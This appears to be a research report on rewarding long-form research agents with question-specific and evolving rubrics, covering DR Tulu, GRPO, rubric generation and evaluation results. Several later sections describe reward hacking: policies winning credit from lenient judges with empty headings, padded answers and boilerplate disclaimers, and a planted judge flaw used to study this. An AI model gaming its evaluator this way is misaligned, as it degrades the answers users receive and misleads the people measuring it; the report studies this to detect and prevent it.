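# Question-specific and evolving rubrics as rewards for long-form research agents

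## Research agents, rubric scores and training by reward

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by searching for sources, reading them and writing a long answer with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents under the name "deep research". Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each attempt at a question a number, called the reward, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. For a long report, the reward can come from a rubric, a list of criteria that a second language model checks the answer against. Developers can write one rubric for every question or a separate rubric for each, and can keep the rubrics fixed during training or revise them as the model changes.

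The best-documented case of rubric revision is DR Tulu, an open research agent from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and several other institutions. They released it in November 2025 and published it the next year at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and generated new criteria at every training step from the model's own attempts, a method they named Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER).

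### One question, from search to answer

DR Tulu works in a loop with four kinds of action: think, use a tool, answer and cite. When it thinks, it writes out a plan or some reasoning. Its tools are a Google search that returns short snippets, a browser that opens a page, and a search over scientific papers that returns paragraphs. The model's output and the tool results are added to the text it reads before its next step. The loop ends when the model writes its answer, in which it wraps each supported statement in a tag that points to a particular snippet.

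Shao and colleagues print one such run. The agent was asked how "narrow" and "broad" approaches to reporting on corporate social responsibility differ in their scope and in the stakeholders they address. It planned to find definitions and then compare published reporting standards. In its first search, it found an article with the remark that the choice between the two depends on the intended scope and audience. It then noted what was still missing and searched for a standard on stakeholder engagement. After three searches, it noted that no source defined both terms directly but judged the evidence sufficient. It began its answer with a short summary, citing a snippet to support the point that a company can narrow its reporting to what securities law requires.

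The whole attempt, searches and final answer together, is a *rollout*. The model in training is the *policy*.

### Why a report has no answer key

Answers to short questions are easy to reward. *ReSearch* (2025), a method for training a model to search while it reasons, mechanically checks only whether the rollout follows the required format and how well the final answer matches the answer key. It measures the match by F1, which combines precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the key) with recall (the share of the key's words that appear in the answer).

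One question in the benchmark SimpleQA is which two scientists first isolated the bacterium *Azotobacter salinestris*. If the answer key is "Page and Shivprasad", an answer with the same three words gets an F1 of 1, and "Shivprasad" alone gets 0.5. A correct fourteen-word sentence containing both names gets only about 0.35, because eleven of its words are not in the key. To work around this, *ReSearch* has the model put its short answer in a marked box. When Shao and colleagues selected short examples for an earlier training stage, they accepted an answer if its F1 exceeded 0.9 or if a language model judged it identical in meaning to the key.

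Neither patch helps with a report, because a report has no short answer to check. Two good reports on whether a city should buy electric buses might share few sentences and stress different things. Shao and colleagues give two reasons why such reports are hard to score. Long questions are often under-specified, so there can be several reasonable views of what makes a good answer. Checking an answer also takes current outside information that a language model may not have in memory.

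A developer could still train an agent on short questions and hope that the skill carries over to long reports, but the evidence for this is mixed. On four benchmarks for long answers, Shao and colleagues found that two agents trained mainly on short answers, Search-R1-7B and ASearcher-Web-7B, averaged 14.9 and 10.3. Qwen3-8B, given ten search results and no extra training, averaged 36.5. Yet Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent whose training also relied on short answers, averaged 50.0, against 65.6 for DR Tulu. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and starting point, and the agents with short-answer training wrote no citations, which lowered their scores on one of the four benchmarks. Still, the results suggest that rewarding the report itself is worthwhile.

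### Scoring a report with a rubric

The rubric comes from education, where teachers use it to make their standards explicit. In a survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define it for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. They want criteria that can be checked one at a time, with the same result from different graders. They also distinguish rubrics by level of detail. A holistic judgment gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives separate marks for dimensions such as depth or clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

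Papers sometimes use the word "rubric" for a whole list of criteria and sometimes for one item on it, and DR Tulu uses it both ways. Here a *rubric* is the whole list and a *criterion* is one item. Each criterion has a *weight*, a number for how much it counts, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The *judge* is the language model that decides how far an answer meets a criterion.

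In DR Tulu each question has its own rubric, as in the earlier method Rubrics as Rewards. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, receives the question, the final answer and a single criterion, with the instruction to consider nothing else. It returns a mark from 0 to 2, which the program halves, so the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. Shao and colleagues argue that concrete items leave less room for a judge's biases than a request for one overall verdict. The score of an answer *y* to a question *x* is then

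$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, J(r_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where *r*ₖ is the *k*-th criterion, *w*ₖ its weight and *J* the judge's score. The top line adds up weight times score over all criteria, and the bottom line adds up the positive weights only.

An invented rubric for the question about electric buses shows how this works:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
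| Compares lifetime costs, including charging equipment | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gives measured figures for the loss of range in winter | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Explains that emissions depend on how the local grid makes its power | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presents a manufacturer's advertised range as a measured one | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 4 and the positive weights to 6, so the answer scores 4/6, or 0.67. Without the fault in the last row it would have scored 0.83.

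The denominator leaves out negative weights so that a faultless answer scores exactly 1. Dividing by the sum of all four weights would give it 6/4. Scores can also fall below zero, and an answer with the fault and no merits gets −0.33. HealthBench, one of the four benchmarks above, also has criteria for harmful content, and ASearcher scored −13.0 on it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies exploitation of rubrics, divides by the sum of all the weights, so the two formulas agree whenever every weight is positive. Its judge answers only yes or no and marks all the criteria in a single call. DR Tulu trains on 32 questions at a time with eight rollouts each, so judging each criterion of a ten-criterion rubric separately would take 2,560 calls per training step instead of 256.

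The rubric score is the main part of DR Tulu's reward, which also includes format, search and citation rewards. The format reward checks for a marked answer, at least one citation and at least one search. The search reward increases with the number of searches, up to three. The citation reward depends on whether the citations point to real snippets and whether a language model judges that those snippets support the claims.

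### How the policy learns from the score

A score of 0.67 could be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one, so the training algorithm needs an expected reward to compare it with. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict that reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources. GRPO samples several outputs for the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

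Each rollout's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the rewards spread):

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the text of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether the sentence it belongs to is good or bad. DR Tulu leaves out text returned by the tools, which the policy did not write. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, but this does not affect the comparison.

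Suppose that four rollouts, A to D, answer the bus question. Rollout A is the answer from the first table.

| Rollout | Costs (3) | Winter range (2) | Emissions (1) | Advertised range (−2) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.52 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.51 |
| D | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | −1.18 |

The average score is 0.625. Training pushes the policy strongly towards B and away from D, and A has almost no effect.

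The costs column holds the heaviest criterion in the rubric, and every rollout meets it. Removing this criterion changes the scores to 0.33, 1, 0 and −0.33 but leaves the advantages the same. The criterion had added the same amount to all four scores, which subtracting the average removes, and had enlarged their denominator, which dividing by the standard deviation removes. The result would be the same if all four rollouts had failed it. So a criterion on which every rollout scores the same contributes nothing to learning, whatever its weight.

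That cancellation is exact only if the rubric score is the whole reward. If a trainer adds another reward, such as one for citations, before the comparison, the dead criterion does some harm. It takes up half of the positive weight, which reduces the gap between B and D from 1.33 to 0.67, so the added reward counts for relatively more.

Whole groups of attempts can also tie. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, study the case where a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. They prove that the update is a contrast between the right and wrong attempts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the marks. With eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all eight get the same mark. Using the solve rates recorded in a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44 percent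 of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong and so produce no update.

Rubric totals seldom tie like this because they add up several criteria. But a single criterion is close to a right-or-wrong mark, so the same calculation applies if we treat the rollouts as independent. When a rollout meets a criterion 90 percent of the time, all eight meet it in 43 percent of groups, and at 99 percent, all eight meet it in 92 percent of groups. A fixed rubric therefore gives less guidance as the policy improves, even if nobody exploits it and every criterion was sensible to begin with.

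*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines one repair for right-or-wrong rewards. When every attempt in a group is right, it adds artificial failures so that the right attempts score above the group average again. Adding more failures gives each right attempt a larger advantage, but the paper reports that a larger advantage does not lead to better performance. Rubrics allow another repair, used in DR Tulu's revision loop, which is to replace criteria that don't distinguish the current rollouts with ones that do.

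### When the score and the quality part

Reward hacking means raising the training score without making the improvement it is meant to measure. A policy would be hacking the cost criterion above if it learned to get full marks from the judge by inserting a heading on lifetime costs and one confident but empty sentence.

Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it broadly as a policy exploiting misspecification in the reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) follows an older, narrower definition, which requires the true objective to get worse as the reward rises. *Rubric Dropout* defines it in terms of the judge. The policy fits the training judge's preferences, which produces a wide gap between that judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from a different model family. This report uses the broad definition, so a run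 counts as reward hacking if scores climb while the quality of the agent's reports stays flat, although the narrow definition would exclude it.

Under any of these definitions, the training score alone cannot reveal the problem. Detecting it requires human graders or a *reference judge*, which is a stronger or independent judge not used in training. Reference judges can also be wrong, and *Rubric Dropout* cautions that its own is not ground truth.

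GRPO reinforces whatever separates high-scoring rollouts from low-scoring ones within a group, so it rewards an empty heading that wins marks just as it would a real comparison of costs. Once every rollout contains the empty heading, the criterion gives them all the same score and drops out of the update, and nothing in the rubric then pushes the policy to remove the heading. A revised rubric could provide that push by adding a criterion against empty headings, but in DR Tulu another language model has to detect the problem, and the judge that accepted the heading also scores the new criterion. Whether revising the rubric during training keeps the score tied to quality is therefore an open question that needs experiments.

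## Writing a separate rubric for each question

Every method of revising rubrics starts with an initial rubric. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but Shao and colleagues regard human-written rubrics as too costly for training. A language model, the *rubric generator*, can write them instead. The rubrics it writes depend on what it can read, which may be only the question, a *reference answer* (a strong answer to the same question) or search results. Developers can also use one general rubric instead of a separate one for each question.

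### One rubric for every question

Shao and colleagues took their general rubric from the evaluation of WebThinker, an earlier research agent. Its four items require a report to cover its subject comprehensively, discuss each section thoroughly, contain few factual errors and stay on topic. The judge scores all four together as a single criterion, from 0 to 2.

These items apply equally well to a report on electric buses and one on medieval trade, so the judge has to decide what a comprehensive report on each topic contains. It may mistake length and confidence for coverage. A single mark also works poorly with GRPO, because eight rollouts with only three possible marks will often tie.

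In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, on medical and scientific questions. Qwen2.5-7B did worse when trained with this list than with a separate rubric for each question. They attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires and the usual ways of getting it wrong.

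### Rubrics from memory and from reference answers

Shao and colleagues call a rubric *closed-book* if its generator sees only the question. For the bus question, such a generator could easily produce a criterion that requires a discussion of winter range. A criterion that requires a particular figure would have to rely on what the generator learned in training, and the figure might be out of date.

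Gunjal and colleagues supply the missing knowledge with a reference answer. One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven criteria. The two with the most weight, at five points each, cover the formula and the recommended dose. A judge with little medical knowledge can check both.

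The drawback is that the rubric depends on the reference, so an answer that made a good case for a different dose would lose five points. Some references also contain very little information. For a question on whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, the reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol, yet the rubric has seven criteria. The generator could only have drawn the other six from the question and its own memory. One concerns the effect of "immulcifiers", a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

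To measure how much reference answers help, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In every run the judge gave each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10, and only the material the judge worked from changed. The trained model scored 23.9 percent when the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference, 31.7 when the judge compared answers directly with a reference, and 32.0 when the judge used a rubric written without a reference. It scored 35.9 with rubrics derived from reference answers and 34.8 with rubrics written by physicians.

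Gunjal and colleagues call even their weakest rubric's lead over direct comparison significant, but that lead is 0.3 points. A fairer reading is that a rubric written from memory was about as useful as a reference answer alone, and that combining the two helped further. The generator's strength mattered less than one might expect. Across six generators working without references, scores ran from 31.1 to 34.2, and a rubric from the small Qwen-7B-Instruct (31.9) did nearly as well as one from OpenAI's o3-mini (32.4). Giving o3-mini the reference answers added 3.5 points, slightly more than the gap between the best and worst of the six generators.

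None of these tasks involved searching. Good reference answers are harder to get for research questions, and Shao and colleagues argue that a model writing them has limited knowledge that goes out of date.

### Rubrics from search results

DR Tulu's generator reads search results instead. Before generating rubrics, Shao and colleagues selected suitable questions from two collections, SearchArena (questions that users put to search-equipped chatbots) and OpenScholar (scientific questions). A language model graded each question from 1 to 5 on how much searching, planning and synthesis it demands, and on whether someone could evaluate an answer to it. In the grading instructions, "hello" gets a 1, "best running watch" a 3, and a request to count remote programming jobs across the EU by language a 5. About a tenth of the SearchArena questions and a fifth of the OpenScholar ones passed when the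 team first used this filter, to build the earlier imitation data.

For each remaining question, a program searches with the question as the query, using a search over scientific papers for OpenScholar questions and Google with page browsing for SearchArena ones. It passes the question and the top ten results to GPT-4.1-mini, with instructions to list the elements a high-quality answer should contain, using only the supplied snippets as evidence. The model sorts these elements into three groups: "Answer Critical" (at least five elements), "Valuable" and "Context". Each element has a list of specifics, each with the identifier of a snippet.

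For the bus question, a critical element on winter range might contain a measured loss of range in a named city and the share of that loss due to cabin heating, each with its source. The prompt calls for elements like this, which combine several precise requirements. Combining them makes the rubric demanding, but it fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' advice to split criteria into independent units. An answer that gives the loss but omits the share due to heating would presumably get half marks, as would one that gives both vaguely, so the score would not distinguish them.

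These initial criteria are *persistent*, meaning that they apply for the whole run while training adds and removes others. DR Tulu used search-based rubrics for only about 5,000 of its roughly 9,000 reinforcement learning questions, which came from SearchArena and OpenScholar. The other 4,000 came from the *Rubrics as Rewards* dataset, and Shao and colleagues kept the rubrics supplied with them, which were derived from reference answers.

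### Comparing fixed rubrics on a research agent

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric without revising the rubrics during training. Each run lasted 500 steps and started from the same early version of DR Tulu, which had learned to imitate example rollouts but had not yet had any reinforcement learning. They tested the resulting models on four benchmarks: SQAv2 (synthesis of scientific literature), HealthBench, ResearchQA (academic questions from many fields) and DeepResearchBench (general research reports).

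| | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Rubrics from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Rubrics from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The averages rise in the expected order, with search-based rubrics scoring highest, but nearly all the improvement is on SQAv2. ResearchQA scores fall in every run, by 1.7 to 3.6 points. Training also lowered the average over the three benchmarks other than SQAv2, though search-based rubrics lowered it least. That average was 48.5 before training, 48.0 with search-based rubrics, and about 46 with general or memory-based ones.

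One reason is probably the training data, since these runs used only the scientific questions from OpenScholar. Another may be the separate reward for citations. The SQAv2 score is the average of four parts, two of which measure citations. In their ablations, Shao and colleagues kept the citation reward on for the first 650 steps, which would cover all of these runs. Training with even the general rubric raised the SQAv2 score by 7.2 points, which is hard to attribute to four vague items. In the full DR Tulu run, better citations account for 11.3 of the 16 points gained on that benchmark.

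Some of the smaller differences could be chance. Shao and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on the same questions, and its two scores differed by an average of 9.8 points per question on ResearchQA and 17.1 on HealthBench. Most of this variation averages out over many hundreds of questions, leaving an uncertainty of roughly half a point in each comparison. The drops on ResearchQA are too large for this variation to explain, but it could explain the search-based run's 0.4-point gain on HealthBench. A second training run could also give different results.

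### How specific the criteria are

Shao and colleagues also examined the criteria, which they class as *assertive* or *descriptive*. An assertive criterion states something concrete about the content, as in "The response should mention benchmarks A and B", while a descriptive one asks only that the answer discuss benchmarks. DR Tulu's judge isn't given the search snippets, so it can use a fact from them only if the generator wrote that fact into the criterion. With a descriptive criterion, an answer may get full marks for a superficial mention or an invented fact.

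A version of GPT-4o with web search classified the criteria and checked the assertive ones. The table includes the evolving criteria that DR Tulu adds during training.

| Rubric | Share of assertive criteria | Factuality of those criteria |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0 | none to check |
| From memory | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| From search results | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Evolving | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Access to search results more than doubles the share of concrete criteria. Revision doesn't raise that share further, and the evolving criteria are assertive slightly less often than the initial ones.

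The factuality column is weaker evidence than it looks. The checking model is prompted to sort factual claims into correct, incorrect and unverified, and not to lower the score for unverified ones. A rubric with five confirmed claims and five unverified ones would therefore score 1.00, which means only that the checker found no claim it could show to be false. The model is also prompted to count the unverified claims, but the published comparison omits that count. The omission matters because a wrong assertive criterion rewards the policy for repeating an error, which makes it worse than a vague one.

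More specific criteria also did not always produce a better model. On SQAv2, the benchmark closest to the training questions, the model trained with memory-based rubrics scored 83.2, while the one trained with the more specific search-based rubrics scored 82.8.

### Writing the question and the rubric together

A rubric generator that starts from a finished question has to guess what the person asking wanted to know, and a single search gives it only a partial view of the evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead first establishes what the available documents can answer, then writes a question and a rubric to match.

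Suppose the starting topic is electric buses. The program retrieves documents on it, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, proposes narrower questions, perhaps on costs, winter performance and emissions. The program retrieves more documents for each question, and the model keeps the question only if some of them help answer it. Winter performance might then split into heating and battery chemistry. The process stops at three levels, with at most six branches at the top and fewer below. The resulting *evidence tree* has about 55 questions on average, each with its own documents.

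The model then works back up from the narrowest questions, the leaves of the tree. It merges their content into broader summaries, dropping marginal details, until it can write one natural research question and a set of criteria taken from the leaves. For the buses, the question might be how cost, cold weather and the local power supply affect a city's case for buying them. Every part of that question has supporting documents and a criterion to check it. A finished rubric has seven criteria on average. About 58 percent are factual and come with supporting documents, and the rest concern comparison or reasoning.

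Finally, GPT-5.1 checks that the criteria match the question and that the evidence supports them. It dropped 7.9 percent of the 9,838 candidates, revised 91.5 percent and left 0.6 percent unchanged.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, on these pairs with fixed rubrics. After 140 steps it averaged 68.3 on SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench, against 68.2 for a DR Tulu checkpoint from step 1,900. The final DR Tulu model, from step 4,000, averages 69.8. With 18,000 training examples and 280 steps, Zhu and colleagues reached 69.4. Zhu and colleagues did not test on HealthBench.

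DeepRubric used much less computation than DR Tulu, though exactly how much less is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues count 750 GPU-hours for DeepRubric's 140 training steps and 9,700 for DR Tulu's 1,900. But DeepRubric searched local copies of Wikipedia and OpenScholar during training, while DR Tulu relied on outside search services whose limits slowed it down, so some of its GPU-hours were spent waiting. Counting rollouts avoids this problem, and DeepRubric used 71,680, about a seventh of DR Tulu's 486,400. The two projects also used different questions, judges and imitation data, so the near-tie cannot show whether a good fixed rubric replaces revision. Training for much longer than one pass through the original 9,000 examples didn't raise scores further and could lower them.

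A more controlled experiment kept DeepRubric's questions and changed only the rubrics. Each run lasted 75 steps, from a starting average of 60.8.

| Rubric | SQAv2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence tree, with revision by GPT-5.1 | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, no revision | 83.8 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
| From memory | 83.2 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
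| From search results | 80.6 | 72.1 | 37.3 | 63.3 |

Here search-based rubrics do worse on average than memory-based ones, the reverse of DR Tulu's ranking. But in both experiments, memory-based rubrics score higher on SQAv2 and search-based ones on ResearchQA. The experiments disagree on DeepResearchBench, and DR Tulu's average also includes HealthBench, where search-based rubrics had their largest lead. Reading ten search results before writing the criteria therefore does not reliably help. One possible reason is that ten results may cover a broad question poorly, and a generator told to use only those results will build its criteria around them.

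Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the tree. That holds against search-based rubrics, where removing the revision step cuts the lead from 3.8 points to 2.3. Against memory-based rubrics, the lead falls from 2.3 points to 0.8, so most of it comes from having a model correct the draft. The correcting model doesn't have to be GPT-5.1, since DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 67.0 in the same role.

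Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics without training anything. Their trained agent wrote 750 reports, and they made a corrupted copy of each by replacing three to five facts, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. The original scored higher than its copy in 93.9 percent of pairs under the evidence-tree rubrics and 86.8 percent under search-based rubrics, leaving 46 and 99 pairs in which it did not. The test may favour the evidence trees somewhat, because the agent that wrote the reports had trained on such rubrics and probably tended to include the kind of fact they check.

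The method draws its questions only from what Wikipedia and a collection of papers cover, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that real users may ask for other things. It also cannot supply a rubric for a question someone has already asked, because it generates its own questions.

### What the first rubric cannot anticipate

Search results and evidence trees make a rubric more factually accurate, but the generator still writes it before seeing any of the policy's answers. That makes criteria that penalize faults especially hard to write. *Rubrics as Rewards* includes such "pitfall" criteria, but in one comparison the trained model scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench with or without them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful pitfalls requires predicting a model's most common or most serious failures, which often takes human intuition and expertise.

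The wording of a pitfall can also cause scoring errors. Gunjal and colleagues print two example rubrics in which the pitfall has a weight of −1. The bicarbonate pitfall describes the fault, failing to mention the risk of overcorrection, but the boric acid pitfall describes an answer that avoids the fault. Applied literally, DR Tulu's formula would take a point off a good answer for matching the boric acid pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this in their own training by phrasing pitfalls positively and giving them positive weights.

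In a small experiment by Shao and colleagues, a rubric missed an unforeseen fault. They trained Qwen3-8B on a single request, for a survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation (having a language model answer with the help of retrieved documents). The rubric's only criterion was that the response should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some rollouts answered with Python code. One program loaded a nonexistent file of survey responses and looked for similar entries, as if the request had been about questionnaires. The rubric did not penalize this. It was deliberately thin, and an item on coherence would probably have caught the problem, so the experiment shows that such gaps can occur but not how often they occur in a full rubric.

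The generator also cannot determine in advance which criteria will separate the rollouts. Shao and colleagues prompt it for challenging elements, but what challenges an 8-billion-parameter model at step 1 may be routine at step 1,000. The agent can also find evidence that the generator did not, because the initial rubric rests on one round of searching, while the agent can make up to ten tool calls and follow up what it finds. If the agent finds a newer study that contradicts the ten original results, it gets no credit under the rubric for saying so and may lose points.

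Finally, the generator has no record of which empty phrases the judge will accept as meeting a criterion. Some methods attack the rubric before training to find these loopholes, which the policy would otherwise usually find first.

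## How a policy exploits a fixed rubric

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better reports. It can produce text that the judge credits by mistake, or it can meet the listed criteria while its reports get worse in ways that no criterion covers.

The bus rubric shows the difference between a *judge error* and a *rubric omission*. Its most heavily weighted criterion requires a comparison of lifetime costs that includes charging equipment. If a report compares purchase price, energy and maintenance over twelve years but leaves out chargers, and the judge still gives it full marks, the judge has made an error that a more careful judge would avoid. Now suppose another report meets every criterion, including the one on chargers, but is three times longer than necessary and misstates the law on battery recycling. The rubric has no criterion on length or recycling, and because of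 this omission even a perfect judge would give the report full marks.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study by a team at Scale AI, measures the two separately.

### When the judge is wrong

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own fixed rubric. The model answered without searching. They trained it twice in each field, changing only the judge. One judge was GPT-4o-mini, the kind of cheap model developers often use as a judge, and the other was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers by the same rubrics but took no part in training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's score therefore comes from the judging.

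On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and it mostly erred by giving credit when the majority did not. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8 percent of all criteria and wrongly denied it on 4.4 percent.

To track these errors through training, the team graded 300 test questions every 25 steps. At each checkpoint, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The policy seems to have just learned to meet these criteria. The *exploitation rate* is the share of them, by weight, that all three panel members reject. The team required all three to reject a criterion to keep the measure cautious.

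Under GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, and by the end most of the policy's apparent improvement was credit that no panel member would have given. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same 25-point rise in exploitation on the medical questions. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

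On HealthBench, an external check, the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 at step 350 and stayed near that score.

To check how far the panel could be trusted, the team compared all the judges with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts on answers written by GPT-4 models. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the passes and the fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so some of the credits it appears to have given wrongly may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Judges that differed by four to six points on ordinary answers thus differed greatly once a policy had trained against them.

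The team also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them, as with the missing chargers. In 35 percent, the judge treated something unstated as stated. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a similar topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

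The first kind matters for DR Tulu because Shao and colleagues had their generator combine requirements in this way. Giving half marks for a partial match reduces the problem. Grading each criterion in a separate call probably helps little. The Scale AI judges graded a whole rubric at once, and in the comparison with medical experts, grading one criterion at a time changed agreement by less than 1.5 points.

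Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the team looked for a warning sign they could measure without an outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each question, and calculated how probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap*, which is based on these probabilities, shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or just before the last checkpoint in every run, so it never indicated that training should stop.

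### When the rubric leaves something out

The medical run went wrong even though its judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is fairly accurate. The team had the final model from that run and the untrained model answer the same 500 questions, then asked the panel of three models to compare the answers. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Excluding questions where either comparison ended in a tie, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it on 304 of 432 questions.

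The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

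The content of the rubrics may explain why. The team classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight is on those that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6 percent is on those concerning errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent in the second. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 26 to 60 percent, while the share met among criteria that require a specific factual statement rose from 21 to 34 percent. Advice to consult a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so it is easy to learn.

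There is reason to discount the panel's verdict somewhat, because the judges were not neutral about length. Their instructions for the rubric-free comparison say that a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and five or more a 1, so an answer nearly three times as long would lose marks even if the same share of its claims were wrong. When the team followed individual questions across checkpoints, meeting more "contain something" criteria was associated with more incorrect claims, but hardly at all with a higher share of incorrect claims. The policy may therefore have become more long-winded without becoming less accurate per sentence. Its answers would still be worse to read and contain more false statements.

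Using a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in both fields. But even in the best case, the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons. The team trained each configuration once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They describe the link between the rubrics' weights and the longer answers as a correlation.

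### Planting a flaw in the judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, and the true quality of an answer is unknown, which makes it hard to see where hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this with CHERRL, a training environment with a flaw that they put there themselves. One judge scores the answer by the rubric. A second judge looks only for one chosen habit and adds a bonus if it finds it:

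$$\text{training score}=\text{rubric score}+\alpha\, b$$

Here *b* is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and *α* is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the sum, and the rubric score alone measures quality. Two people graded a sample of answers with the same rubrics, and their grades differed from that score by 0.095 on average on a 0-to-1 scale.

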